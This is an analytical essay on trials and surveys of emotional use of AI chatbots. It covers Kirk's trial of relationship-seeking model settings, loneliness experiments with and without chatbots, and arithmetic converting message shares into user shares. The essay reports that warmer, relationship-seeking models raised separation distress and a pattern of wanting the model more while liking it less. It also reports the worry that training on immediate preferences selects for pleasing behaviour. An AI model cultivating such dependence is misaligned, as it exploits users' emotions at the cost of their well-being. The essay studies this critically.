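The team assigned the models at random, so these differences are good evidence that the relationship-seeking behaviour itself made people feel more understood and sadder when the week's conversations ended.

The model's manner affected separation distress more than the subject of conversation did, while the subject had more effect on reliance. But the reliance score combines a question about wishing to consult the AI between sessions with one about having used its information or advice that week. Some of the 8.61-point gap may only reflect that advice about poor sleep is easier to act on than a discussion of hospital funding. The gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to about 10 in the fourth, so people who talked about their lives came to rely on the model somewhat more over time, relative to the others.

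Attachment was highest at setting 0.5 and lower at setting 1, the most relationship-seeking model. Kirk's team suggest that people are put off when a machine shows too much emotion or claims to have had life experiences.

The team also scored replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and recent models clustered near the equivalent of setting 0.3. The researchers warn that this is close to the setting with the strongest effect in their trial. The warning is reasonable, but they tested no setting between 0 and 0.5, so the effect at 0.3 is estimated from a curve drawn between those two points. The true peak could lie on either side of 0.5. A language model also produced the scores by rating single replies, which may be a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves after a month of personal conversations.

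Participants clearly noticed whether the model remembered them, but memory made no difference to most measures. They rated relationship-seeking models about 9 points more personalised than distant ones, even when their model remembered nothing.

One of the largest effects was on how people saw the model. On a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", people with a relationship-seeking model placed it about 14 points closer to friend. On average, people still placed it nearer to tool.

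### Liking and wanting

Researchers who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure that something gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but someone who has smoked for twenty years may crave cigarettes and barely enjoy them.

Kirk's team measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the model was, and wanting by the weekly rating of separation distress. People found the relationship-seeking models more appealing at first, but over the month that appeal faded and they came to like the distant models more than they had initially. Separation distress from the relationship-seeking models grew over the same period.

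People also felt less understood over time, with ratings falling by an average of 1.7 points a week, and faster with relationship-seeking models. The team's estimates imply falls of about 2.2 points a week at setting 1 and 1.2 at setting −1. Over the three weeks between the first and last questionnaires, this difference would narrow the gap between the two settings by about 3 points, so the warmer models probably kept most of their advantage.

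Gausen warns that companies that train chatbots on people's immediate preferences may be selecting for behaviour that pleases people in the first conversation but does nothing for them by the twentieth. The fading appeal supports this concern, but the participants were paid to come back, which makes it harder to know whether real users would have stayed with a distant model long enough to warm to it.

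The team then fitted separate trend lines for each person's liking and wanting, and sorted people by whether each line rose or fell.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers say the 23.4% of participants who liked the model less but wanted it more showed signs of becoming dependent. Relationship-seeking models made this pattern more common. The team reported the increase as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one more to be harmed.

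The reported odds ratio of 1.32 corresponds to about 21 people in 100 with the profile among those given a distant model, and 26 in 100 among those given a relationship-seeking one. That is five more people in every 100, or one in 20. Another version of the paper gives one in 23, or 4.3 more in every 100. The difference rose to one in 12, or about eight more in every 100, when the team compared people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model to people who discussed politics with a distant one.

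These numbers are imprecise. Based on the p-value for the first comparison, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 11 to one in 150. The team also used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. For emotional topics alone, the number needed to harm was 28 and the p-value was 0.037. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.074, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

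### How much of the dependency profile could be noise?

The four profiles depend only on whether each line slopes up or down. A woman whose liking falls from 70 to 69 while her sadness at parting rises from 20 to 21 has the same profile as a man whose liking falls from 90 to 40 while his sadness rises to 80.

Small slopes are also unreliable. The team estimated wanting from each person's four Friday answers to a single question. If someone answers 30, 35, 28 and 33, a straight line fitted to the answers rises by 0.2 points a week. If the last answer is 32 instead, the line falls. To reduce this noise, the team used a statistical method that pulls uncertain individual lines towards the average trend. But because distress rose on average, someone whose answers hardly changed is likely to be counted as wanting the model more.

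In the table, wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 42.5%. If the two changes were independent, 29% of people would show both (0.682 × 0.425). The actual figure was 23.4%, because liking and wanting tended to move together. This suggests that the combination the team treats as a warning sign was not surprisingly common. The trial does not show that a quarter of chatbot users are becoming dependent.

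The difference between the assigned groups is more trustworthy than the 23.4% figure. Noise in the questionnaires should affect people with warm and distant models about equally, and is more likely to hide a difference than to create one. The team also compared the size of the gap between each person's two slopes, as well as their direction. The gap was 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations larger in the companionship conditions, a moderate effect. Relationship-seeking behaviour therefore probably widens the gap between wanting and liking, but the team planned the profile analysis as exploratory, and it needs repeating.

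### Is sadness at a goodbye dependence?

The trial measured wanting by participants' agreement with one statement: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." A person could say the same about an evening class without being dependent on it.

This statement seems to measure something milder than dependence. At the end of the study, the team told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the model. The 44% who accepted had an average separation distress of 65.6 out of 100, against 35.9 for the rest. The average for all participants was therefore about 49, including those who had spent a month debating policy with a cold model. In the ChatGPT trial, which asked about craving, the average was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 11% of the way up. The two trials involved different people and models, but the gap is large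 enough to suggest that many people are a little sorry when the conversations end but few crave more of them.

The goodbye offer was a useful test because accepting it took time and earned participants nothing. It shows that the sadness rating is somewhat connected to what people do. Yet people with relationship-seeking models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with distant ones. Acceptance was highest at the moderately warm setting but also high at the coldest, perhaps because people were curious how such a model would handle a farewell. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

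People who have chosen an AI companion can feel deeper sadness at losing it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked users of Replika, a companion app, to imagine losing their companion, and then other things they were fond of, such as a favourite app, a car or a pet. The users expected to be about as disappointed by losing the companion as by the other losses, but they expected to mourn it more than anything else except a pet. Imagined grief may differ from real grief, but the answers suggest that disappointment and grief are distinct feelings, which the single question in the Oxford trial cannot separate.

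People grieve for friends they did not depend on, so even real grief does not show dependence. Kirk's team also did not measure whether anyone missed work, slept badly or avoided friends because of the model. The published summary of Gausen's talk nevertheless uses the phrase "addiction-like patterns". Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded, more cautiously, that people can form meaningful bonds with these machines, but that the studies do not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

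Gausen's statement that people "sought" more companionship is also a little too strong. At the end of the month, participants rated how likely they were to turn to AI for company or support in future. Their ratings were about 6 points higher after using a relationship-seeking model than after using a distant one, and about 7 points higher after discussing emotional topics than after discussing political ones. The team did not follow participants afterwards to see whether they acted on these intentions.

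### No detectable change in well-being

Any harm or benefit to people from using relationship-seeking models over the month was too small for the trial to detect. Before and after the study, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and contact with other people. The team combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

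The difference between relationship-seeking and distant models was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13). These narrow intervals largely rule out an average effect larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. The ChatGPT trial could reliably detect only differences of about twice that size or larger.

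As in the ChatGPT trial, a few people may have got much worse without the average showing it, and a month is a short time to study. Loneliness was also only one part of both combined scores, so the result isn't directly comparable with the link the ChatGPT trial found between heavy use and loneliness.

People's mood improved more during a conversation with a relationship-seeking model than with a distant one, by an average of 2.9 points. The improvement shrank by 0.12 points per session with relationship-seeking models and by 0.04 with distant ones. At those rates, the gap would narrow by about 1.5 points over twenty sessions, so some of the advantage probably remained at the end. Anthropic similarly found that tone became slightly more positive within Claude conversations. In this trial, the mood improvements did not lead to better emotional health after a month.

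Conversation topics had a small effect. People assigned emotional topics finished the month in slightly worse emotional health than those assigned political topics, by 0.09 standard deviations, or 0.06 in another version of the paper. A drop of 0.09 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, which is probably too small to notice in a friend. But it runs against the hope that confiding in a chatbot every day is good for people, and because topics were assigned at random, it can't be explained by people in worse emotional health choosing emotional topics.

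### Did emotional topics do harm, or did politics help?

The team compared each group with people who had discussed the same kind of topic in a single session. Emotional health was 0.16 standard deviations better among people who had a month of political conversations (interval 0.08 to 0.25). A month of emotional conversations made no difference (−0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.10). The team concluded that emotional conversations do not harm people directly but take up time they could spend on something better for them.

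One of these figures is probably misprinted. The estimate normally falls in the middle of this kind of interval, and the middle of −0.07 to 0.10 is slightly above zero, so the estimate should probably be +0.01. The correction wouldn't change the finding, because neither value is distinguishable from zero.

A more serious problem is that the two results differ by about 0.15, whereas the randomised comparison within the month-long study found a difference of only 0.09. The remaining 0.06 or so seems to come from the single-session study, in which people who had talked about politics once ended up slightly worse off than people who had talked about their feelings once. That difference was not significant, and one conversation is unlikely to affect anyone's emotional health five weeks later. The difference is probably due to chance, and it makes a month of talking about politics look better for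 people than it was.

The team also did not randomly assign people to one session or twenty. Both groups came from the same pool, but people willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may differ from those who sign up for an afternoon. If the routine of a paid daily task raised everyone's emotional health by 0.1 standard deviations, whatever they discussed, then emotional conversations cancelled out that gain, which is closer to harm than to a missed opportunity. The data are consistent with either interpretation.

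The same weakness affects the claim that attachment needs repeated exposure. After a month, 44% of people said goodbye to the model, compared with 28% after a single session. The paper describes this as twice as likely, but only the odds doubled; the share was about 1.6 times as high. People who completed twenty sessions may also have been more conscientious or more polite.

Timing also complicates the comparison of future intentions. A single session with a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on whether people planned to seek AI companionship. But the team asked these people five weeks after their only conversation, while people in the month-long study answered on the day of their last one. The effect in the longer study might also have faded after five weeks. Surveying both groups after the same delay would help settle this.

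### People who were attached more easily

Some participants became more attached than others regardless of which model they used. People who used AI heavily before the trial scored about 11 points higher on both reliance and separation distress, and about 20 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship, than people who had rarely or never used it. The differences were even larger, often more than 15 points, for people who said beforehand that they liked the idea of warm, sociable AI.

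The team ran 104 tests of whether personal characteristics made people especially sensitive to a relationship-seeking model combined with emotional topics. None was significant after correction for the number of tests, although a trial of this size could easily miss modest differences in sensitivity. Heavy users seem to have been more inclined to become attached to chatbots in general, including distant ones.

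In the ChatGPT trial, heavier users ended up more dependent. In Kirk's trial, people with a history of heavy use reported more attachment even though everyone had roughly the same number of conversations. Some of the link between time and dependence in the ChatGPT trial may therefore come from who becomes a heavy user rather than from the hours spent. But earlier heavy use may also have made these people quick to attach, and a trial that starts after the habit has formed cannot show which came first.

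People with poorer social health at the start found the model slightly less engaging than others did. But they ended the month slightly more inclined to seek AI companionship, by about 3 points for each standard deviation lower in initial social health.

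## Trials that compare a chatbot with no chatbot

Neither the ChatGPT trial nor the Oxford trial had a group without a chatbot. This matters because reported loneliness can fall without one. In an experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked one group only to answer a few questions about loneliness each day for a week, which took about a minute and a half a day. Their loneliness fell by about 1.4 points a day on a 100-point scale, or more than 8 points by the seventh day. If these people had also used a chatbot, and the study had no comparison group, the fall would have looked like the chatbot's effect.

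If the comparison group carries on as usual and fills in the same questionnaires, the trial can account for seasonal changes in loneliness and for the effect of answering the questions. To account for the effect of having a daily task, the comparison group also needs a daily task, such as a word game or a diary.

### Relief within minutes

De Freitas's team also tested single conversations. They randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a friendly chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or sitting alone without a device, and measured their loneliness just before and after.

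| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Another person | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Sitting alone | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

People who sat alone became lonelier, so almost any activity would compare well with that. YouTube is a fairer comparison, but the groups were small, with 54 people using the chatbot and 37 in the YouTube group. Loneliness fell 3.7 points more in the chatbot group. The paper's figures imply a standard error of about 2.4 points for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

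A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, is more convincing. The researchers gave the same model, GPT-4, three different sets of instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among people who talked to a caring companion and by 2.1 among those who talked to a formal assistant, but hardly changed among those whose chatbot would only do arithmetic, unit conversions and grammar. People also felt far more "heard" by the companion than by the assistant. In another experiment, the team asked about loneliness only after the conversation, in case asking beforehand had influenced people's answers. The companion group still scored 11 points lower than the group with the limited chatbot.

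In the week-long experiment, this relief may have faded by the next day. Participants who talked to the companion for 15 minutes every day had loneliness scores that averaged 36.6 just before each conversation and 30.7 just after it. The paper's estimates imply an average of about 36 for the people who only answered questions, so the chatbot users seem to have come back each day about as lonely as people without a chatbot.

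### Two to four weeks of daily conversations

Students in their first term at university often arrive knowing nobody and then make friends, so their loneliness may fall even without help from a chatbot. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 such students to text a chatbot named Sam, text another first-year student or write a short journal entry, every day for two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Without the journal group, the 2% drop might have looked like a small benefit of the chatbot.

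*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that the human partners had an advantage because the students had met them briefly in person. A fellow student can also become someone to have lunch with. These differences complicate the comparison between Sam and a person, but not the one between Sam and a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* adds that Sam seemed to ease negative moods, and that the researchers do not take their results to show that chatbots make people lonelier.

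Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, used a more demanding comparison task. For 21 days, participants spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Both activities are solitary and involve typing on a screen. Of the 183 people who started, 155 finished, and their screenshots showed that they did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

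The two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how satisfied people are with their relationships and place in a community. After one week and after two, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support (about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.5 in the other group), but the difference had disappeared by the end. It is hard to say whether the stronger wish was good or bad, because it may lead someone to call a friend or may just make them feel the lack of one.

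People who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had helped their relationships more. But seeing it as humanlike had no detectable link with their social health scores, so users may be poor judges of how a chatbot affects their social lives.

Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using the app, while 62% of the other group said they had kept playing word games. Using a companion app for ten minutes a day evidently didn't become a habit for most of these people, though they had not sought it out. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people talked to chatbots about personal matters and 60 used AI as they normally would. The first group grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

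In the largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with a chatbot of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Compared with the other half, the people with daily conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the number of participants at 12,365 and reports that they found the conversations pleasant.

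A trial of this size can pick up effects too small for anyone to notice. The researchers calculated in their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), that they could reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 52nd.

The plan also set out rival predictions. Daily conversations might help people make sense of their feelings or lead them to brood, and they might make people more willing to see friends or might take the place of friends. The results fit the more pessimistic prediction in each case, but they don't show that the chatbot caused them, because the comparison group had no daily task. A man asked to discuss his feelings every evening may dwell on his divorce whether he types to ChatGPT or writes in a notebook. The Oxford trial also found slightly worse emotional health after emotional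 topics than after political ones.

According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the comparison group kept up their usual AI use, and the researchers relied on participants to count the days on which they had personal conversations. The trial therefore compares more personal use with less, rather than with none. This would tend to shrink the difference between the groups, so it is no reason to doubt that there was a difference.

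### Taking the chatbot away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid people to stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to stop for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

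During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. This effect is small, and if the p-value is two-sided, its plausible range is about 0.01 to 0.19. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical purposes. About 84% named productivity as their most frequent use, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the collected conversations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT replaces small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas, and that people went back to these when they lost access. Participants described this in only 7.7% of their written answers about their social lives, and reported little or no change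 in 42%.

There are other possible explanations. People who know they are giving up AI for two weeks may decide to use the time to see their friends. The fourteen-day group could also earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with less than $6 for the one-day group. And 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. If the more contented members of the one-day group were the ones who left, giving up AI would look better than it was. The researchers tried to correct for dropout and got similar results, but such corrections work only as far as the available data explain who leaves.

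Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, even though everyone could use AI again and recorded ChatGPT use did not differ significantly between the groups. People may have kept habits they formed without AI. But a third of the one-day group did not answer this last survey, so the later figure is less reliable than the earlier one.

### Why the results differ

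| Trial | Assigned use | Comparison | When researchers measured loneliness | Loneliness with more chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one day | 15 minutes with a companion | Chatbot for arithmetic and grammar | Straight after | Lower |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | 15 minutes a day with a companion | Daily questions only | Straight after each conversation | Lower |
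| Li and colleagues | Daily texting for two weeks | Short journal entry | Over two weeks | About the same |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 10 minutes a day for three weeks | Word games | Weekly | No detectable difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | A personal conversation a day for four weeks | Usual habits | After four weeks | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues | No AI for fourteen days | No AI for one day | During the two weeks and two weeks later | Higher |

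The results differ mostly because they were measured at different times. The two results in favour of chatbots come from questions people answered within minutes of a conversation. A woman who feels less lonely after a friendly evening chat can feel as lonely as ever the next morning, and slightly lonelier by the end of the month if these chats have become her reason for staying in.

A trial can reasonably compare a chatbot with a word game or with people's usual habits, but the two comparisons measure different effects. A word game takes the same ten minutes out of an evening as a conversation with Replika. If chatbots make people lonelier by using up time they would have spent with others, word games should do so too, and the trial would show no difference between the groups. Comparing a chatbot with people's usual habits does capture the effect of lost time, but it also captures any effect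 of having a daily assignment.

Sample size explains some of the remaining difference between the trials' results. With 155 people, Guingrich and Graziano could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is over seven times the smallest effect the French team planned for. Their null result is therefore compatible with either a small rise in loneliness, like the one in France, or a small fall.

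The type of chatbot is a weaker explanation. A companion's manner clearly helped within a single session, when people using the formal assistant got about a quarter as much relief as those using the companion. But Sam and Replika were both companions, and over two or three weeks neither reduced loneliness detectably more than a journal or a word game.

There is good evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness in the minutes after a warm conversation, but no support for the claim that they relieve it over the following weeks. No trial lasting two weeks or more found that the relief builds up.

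The claim that chatbots make people lonely now has some experimental support. Loneliness rose when Fréget's team added personal conversations with a chatbot and fell when Zhao's team took AI away. Together these results are stronger evidence than either alone because the two designs are so different. Still, the effect in Zhao's trial is small, and both results could have explanations other than the chatbot. The findings on mood were also less consistent, since depressed mood rose in Fréget's trial but mood did not change significantly in Zhao's. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) found no association between frequent AI use and later depressive symptoms among American adults. However, it used survey data to imitate a trial, so people had chosen for themselves how much to use AI.

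### Nobody has randomised heavy use

None of these trials assigned anyone to use a chatbot heavily, and none limited how much time existing heavy users could spend on one. The longest assigned conversations lasted about 15 minutes a day. The link between heavy use and loneliness in the ChatGPT trial is therefore still a correlation that no experiment has tested directly.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether people who spent more time with AI each day gained more from giving it up. They found no sign of this, with an estimated difference of 0.002 standard deviations for each standard deviation of daily time. But the p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.09 in either direction, almost as large as the average benefit of stopping. People one standard deviation above average in daily time could have gained nearly twice as much as the average participant without the trial detecting it.

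The trial also enrolled only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who could not face two weeks without ChatGPT would have declined, and worries about dependence are mainly about such people.

People with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from stopping. This may be because the effects of use build up over years, as Zhao's team suggest, or because people who signed up early differ from those who signed up later.

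A University of Calgary study that is now recruiting, *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*, could reveal more about people who find it hard to stop using chatbots. It has four phases over about two weeks: normal use, a block that participants can bypass, a full block, and normal use again. The study is mainly about thinking, productivity and stress, and it sets no daily limit on use. But if a participant keeps bypassing the first block, the researchers would directly observe a difficulty in stopping that the other trials could measure only through questionnaires.

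## How a small share of messages can involve many people

A third of the British adults in the Oxford trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed all 2,028 participants before the trial began. Of these participants, 8% used AI this way weekly and 4% daily. These figures are compatible with the 2.9% of Claude conversations and the 1.9% of ChatGPT messages because the survey measures the share of people rather than the share of use. Someone who used AI this way once in a year counts fully in the survey, even if that conversation is one of hundreds in the logs.

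### How many people report emotional use

In November 2026, Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of 15,925 people (Век, *Исследование*, 2026) in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that the respondents were 15 to 22 years old, and that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had looked up information with it.

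The match with the British 33% is a coincidence, since the ages, countries and questions were different. It is also unclear how much companionship the figure represents. Gault writes in one place that 33% "had an AI companion" and in another that they had used AI as one, and only the first suggests a lasting relationship. In the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half the respondents had used AI only a few times or not at all in the past month, so some of those who said yes may have had only a handful of conversations.

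A broad survey question can greatly increase the number of people counted. In May 2026, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 4,031 American adult internet users for *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026). *The Rise of AI Companions* classed 27% of them as "AI companion users". According to the accompanying report of the same title from the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), people qualified if they had used a chatbot for any one of seven purposes in the past six months. One of the seven was to amuse or entertain themselves, so someone who had only asked ChatGPT for funny poems would count.

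| Use in the past six months | Share of "companion users" | Share of all adult internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Company when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Roleplay | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

People could choose several uses, so the rows can't be added to get a total. Without entertainment, the 27% figure would be between 10% and 27%, depending on how many people chose only entertainment. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) nevertheless describes the whole 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI, although one of those people wrote, "I don't have a relationship with AI and I don't want one."

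The same people also gave different answers when the wording changed. Only 20% of the companion users chose company when lonely from the list, but 38% agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". The list covered six months and the statement had no time limit, which may explain some of the gap. People also tend to agree with statements that researchers show them.

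Other wording can make the figure too low. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes how a research team tested its questions and found that many young people attached a stigma to the term "AI companion" but responded much better to "AI character". Some of the young people in Gallup's survey may have denied having a companion because of that stigma.

Memory is another problem. A woman who asked ChatGPT about a row with her sister eleven months ago may have forgotten the conversation, or she may think one from fourteen months ago took place within the past year. She may also answer no because she thinks of the conversation as ordinary advice, although it would be affective under Anthropic's definition.

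The British figure may be too high because everyone who answered had signed up to talk to an AI for a month. Kirk and colleagues matched their sample to the census, but not on interest in chatbots. If people who had used AI for emotional support were twice as likely to join, a true share of 20% would appear as 33%. Rainie and Husser's respondents had not signed up for a study like this, but they belonged to online survey panels, whose members may be more comfortable with chatbots than other people.

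The surveys therefore don't show that a third of adults rely on chatbots emotionally. But 10% of American internet users had asked for personal advice, which is still several times the share in the logs. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reveals How (and Which) People Are Using ChatGPT* mentions a study in which about half of adult users had turned to a chatbot for "psychological support" within a year. The surveys' faults probably don't explain the whole gap between their figures and the logs.

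### Different populations with the same 2.9%

Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 conversations with a chatbot, and 2.9% of the 20,000 conversations, or 580, are affective. If every conversation had the same 2.9% chance of being affective, about 44% of people would have at least one (1 − 0.971^20). If the affective conversations were instead concentrated in as few people as possible, 29 people would have only affective conversations and the other 971 would have none.

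| How the 580 affective conversations are spread | People who have any | Average for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has more than one | 580 (58%) | 1 |
| By chance | about 445 (44%) | 1.3 |
| Among a tenth of people | 100 (10%) | 5.8 |
| Among people who have no other kind | 29 (2.9%) | 20 |

A few people can also account for most affective conversations even when many people have them. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people have only affective conversations, totaling 400 of the 580, and another 180 people have one each. Then 2% of people produce more than two-thirds of the affective conversations, yet 20% of people have had at least one. This fits Phang and colleagues' finding that a few heavy voice users had very high shares, as well as surveys in which many people report some emotional use.

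Survey results match the logs much more closely when researchers ask about a person's main use. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, for instance, most people named productivity as their most frequent use. Someone with one affective conversation in twenty would truthfully answer "productivity" to Zhao's team and "yes" to Kirk's.

The same arithmetic helps explain why emotional use is more common among people who use AI a lot. Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users were 11 times as likely to have sought companionship or support from it. In the American survey, 66% of daily chatbot users qualified as companion users, compared with 30% of those who used one a few times a year. If every conversation had a 2.9% chance of being affective, someone with 5 conversations would have a 14% chance of at least one, and someone with 100 would have a 95% chance. Heavy users would therefore report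 emotional use more often even if they were no more inclined than anyone else to confide in a chatbot.

### Converting messages into people

To turn a share of messages into a share of people, researchers need two further numbers:

share of people = share of messages × average messages per user ÷ average affective messages per affective user

For example, if 1,000 people send 25 messages each and 2% of those 25,000 messages are affective, there are 500 affective messages. If the people who send affective messages send an average of five each, there are 100 of them, or 10% of the group. This calculation works only if all the numbers cover the same people and the same period.

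OpenAI has published enough data to do part of this calculation for ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues report, in the opening of their paper as quoted by National Review, that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. If 1.9% of those messages were about relationships and personal reflection, the average user sent 0.49 of them a week, or roughly one a fortnight. This is approximate because the 1.9% covers a longer period than July. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people send these messages, but the formula gives their share of users for any assumed average number of such messages per sender.

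| Average messages on these topics, per person who sends any in a week | Share of weekly users who send any |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 8% |
| 26 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% |

As the last row shows, the share of people can even be smaller than the share of messages if the people who discuss their relationships send far more messages than average.

The two middle rows match the British survey. Between 8% and 12% of participants used AI for company or support at least once a week, depending on whether the 8% already includes the daily users. ChatGPT's 1.9% would fit this if these people sent four to six messages a week about their relationships or themselves, which is one short conversation. If only half of British adults used a chatbot in a typical week, the share of users seeking company or support would double, and they would need to average only two or three such messages.

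Even if only 1.9% of messages fall into OpenAI's category, one user in ten, or even one in five, could be turning to ChatGPT about something personal each week. This doesn't confirm the survey's result, because the survey asked about all chatbots and didn't cover the same topics as OpenAI's category.

For emotional attachment, OpenAI published both shares (0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages), and the formula gives an average of about five flagged messages a week for each flagged user. Rounding in the two percentages alone could put the result between about four and six. The traffic figure dates from July 2025 and the attachment figures from October. Growth in users between those months doesn't affect the result, because the number of users cancels out, but a change in how much each person writes would. If the average had risen from 26 messages a week to 30 once schools and universities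 reopened, the result would be six.

Five messages would be about a fifth of what an average user sends in a week, but only one in forty for someone who sends 200. OpenAI could therefore count a person as potentially attached even if nearly all their messages that week were about practical matters, such as spreadsheets.

The formula fails if the two shares use different definitions. OpenAI also reports possible suicidal thinking in 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, which would give nearly nine messages each. That result isn't valid because the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

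### A week's users and a year's users

The surveys also cover much longer periods than the logs. The British question covered a year and the American one six months, while Anthropic's sample covered thirteen days and OpenAI's estimate of attachment one week.

If 2% of users have an affective conversation in any given week, the share over a year could still be 2%, if they are always the same people. If each week's 2% were drawn at random from all users, it would be 65%. The British answers suggest that the true share lies well between these figures. Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the participants who had used AI for company or support in the past year did so less than once a week. A woman whose marriage breaks up in March might talk to ChatGPT every night for three weeks and then stop. In a survey that December, she would report having used AI for support in the past year, but she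 would appear in only three of the year's 52 weekly counts.

Attachment presumably lasts longer than the need for advice about a quarrel, so OpenAI's 0.15% would probably grow less if measured over a year. If an entirely new group of people became attached every three months, the yearly figure would be about 0.6%.

### When other traffic grows

The emotional share of chatbot conversations can fall even if people confide in chatbots as often as before. Suppose a man has ten conversations with Claude each week, one of them about his divorce. He then takes a programming job and adds thirty weekly conversations about code. The emotional share of his conversations drops from 10% to 2.5%, although he still talks about the divorce once a week. A company's overall share falls in the same way if programmers use its chatbot for more work or if many new customers only want help with code.

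Unlike the share of affective messages, the number of affective messages per user doesn't fall when people also use a chatbot more for other tasks. This number is the share multiplied by the average messages per user, so if coding doubles the average and halves the share, it stays the same. For tracking emotional use over time, the figure of half an affective message per user per week on ChatGPT is a more useful starting point than the 1.9% share.

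Work messages on ChatGPT grew more slowly than other messages in the year to mid-2025, so they probably weren't what kept the share of emotional messages low. But requests for homework help or recipes can lower that share just as much as requests for code.

### Chatbots that the two companies cannot see

Anthropic and OpenAI count only their own traffic. Among the American companion users, 54% mainly used ChatGPT and 3% mainly used Claude. More than four in ten mainly used a chatbot that neither company's logs cover, and for most of them it was Google's Gemini.

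Companion apps are missing too, though this seems to leave out fewer adults than one might expect. Only 8% of the companion users had used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 1% used it as their main chatbot. Rainie and Husser did not list Replika, but only 2% chose "other". Kirk and colleagues report that 68% used general-purpose AI and 5% used AI designed for companionship. They do not make clear whether these are percentages of all participants or only of those who had sought company or support, but general-purpose AI was far more common either way.

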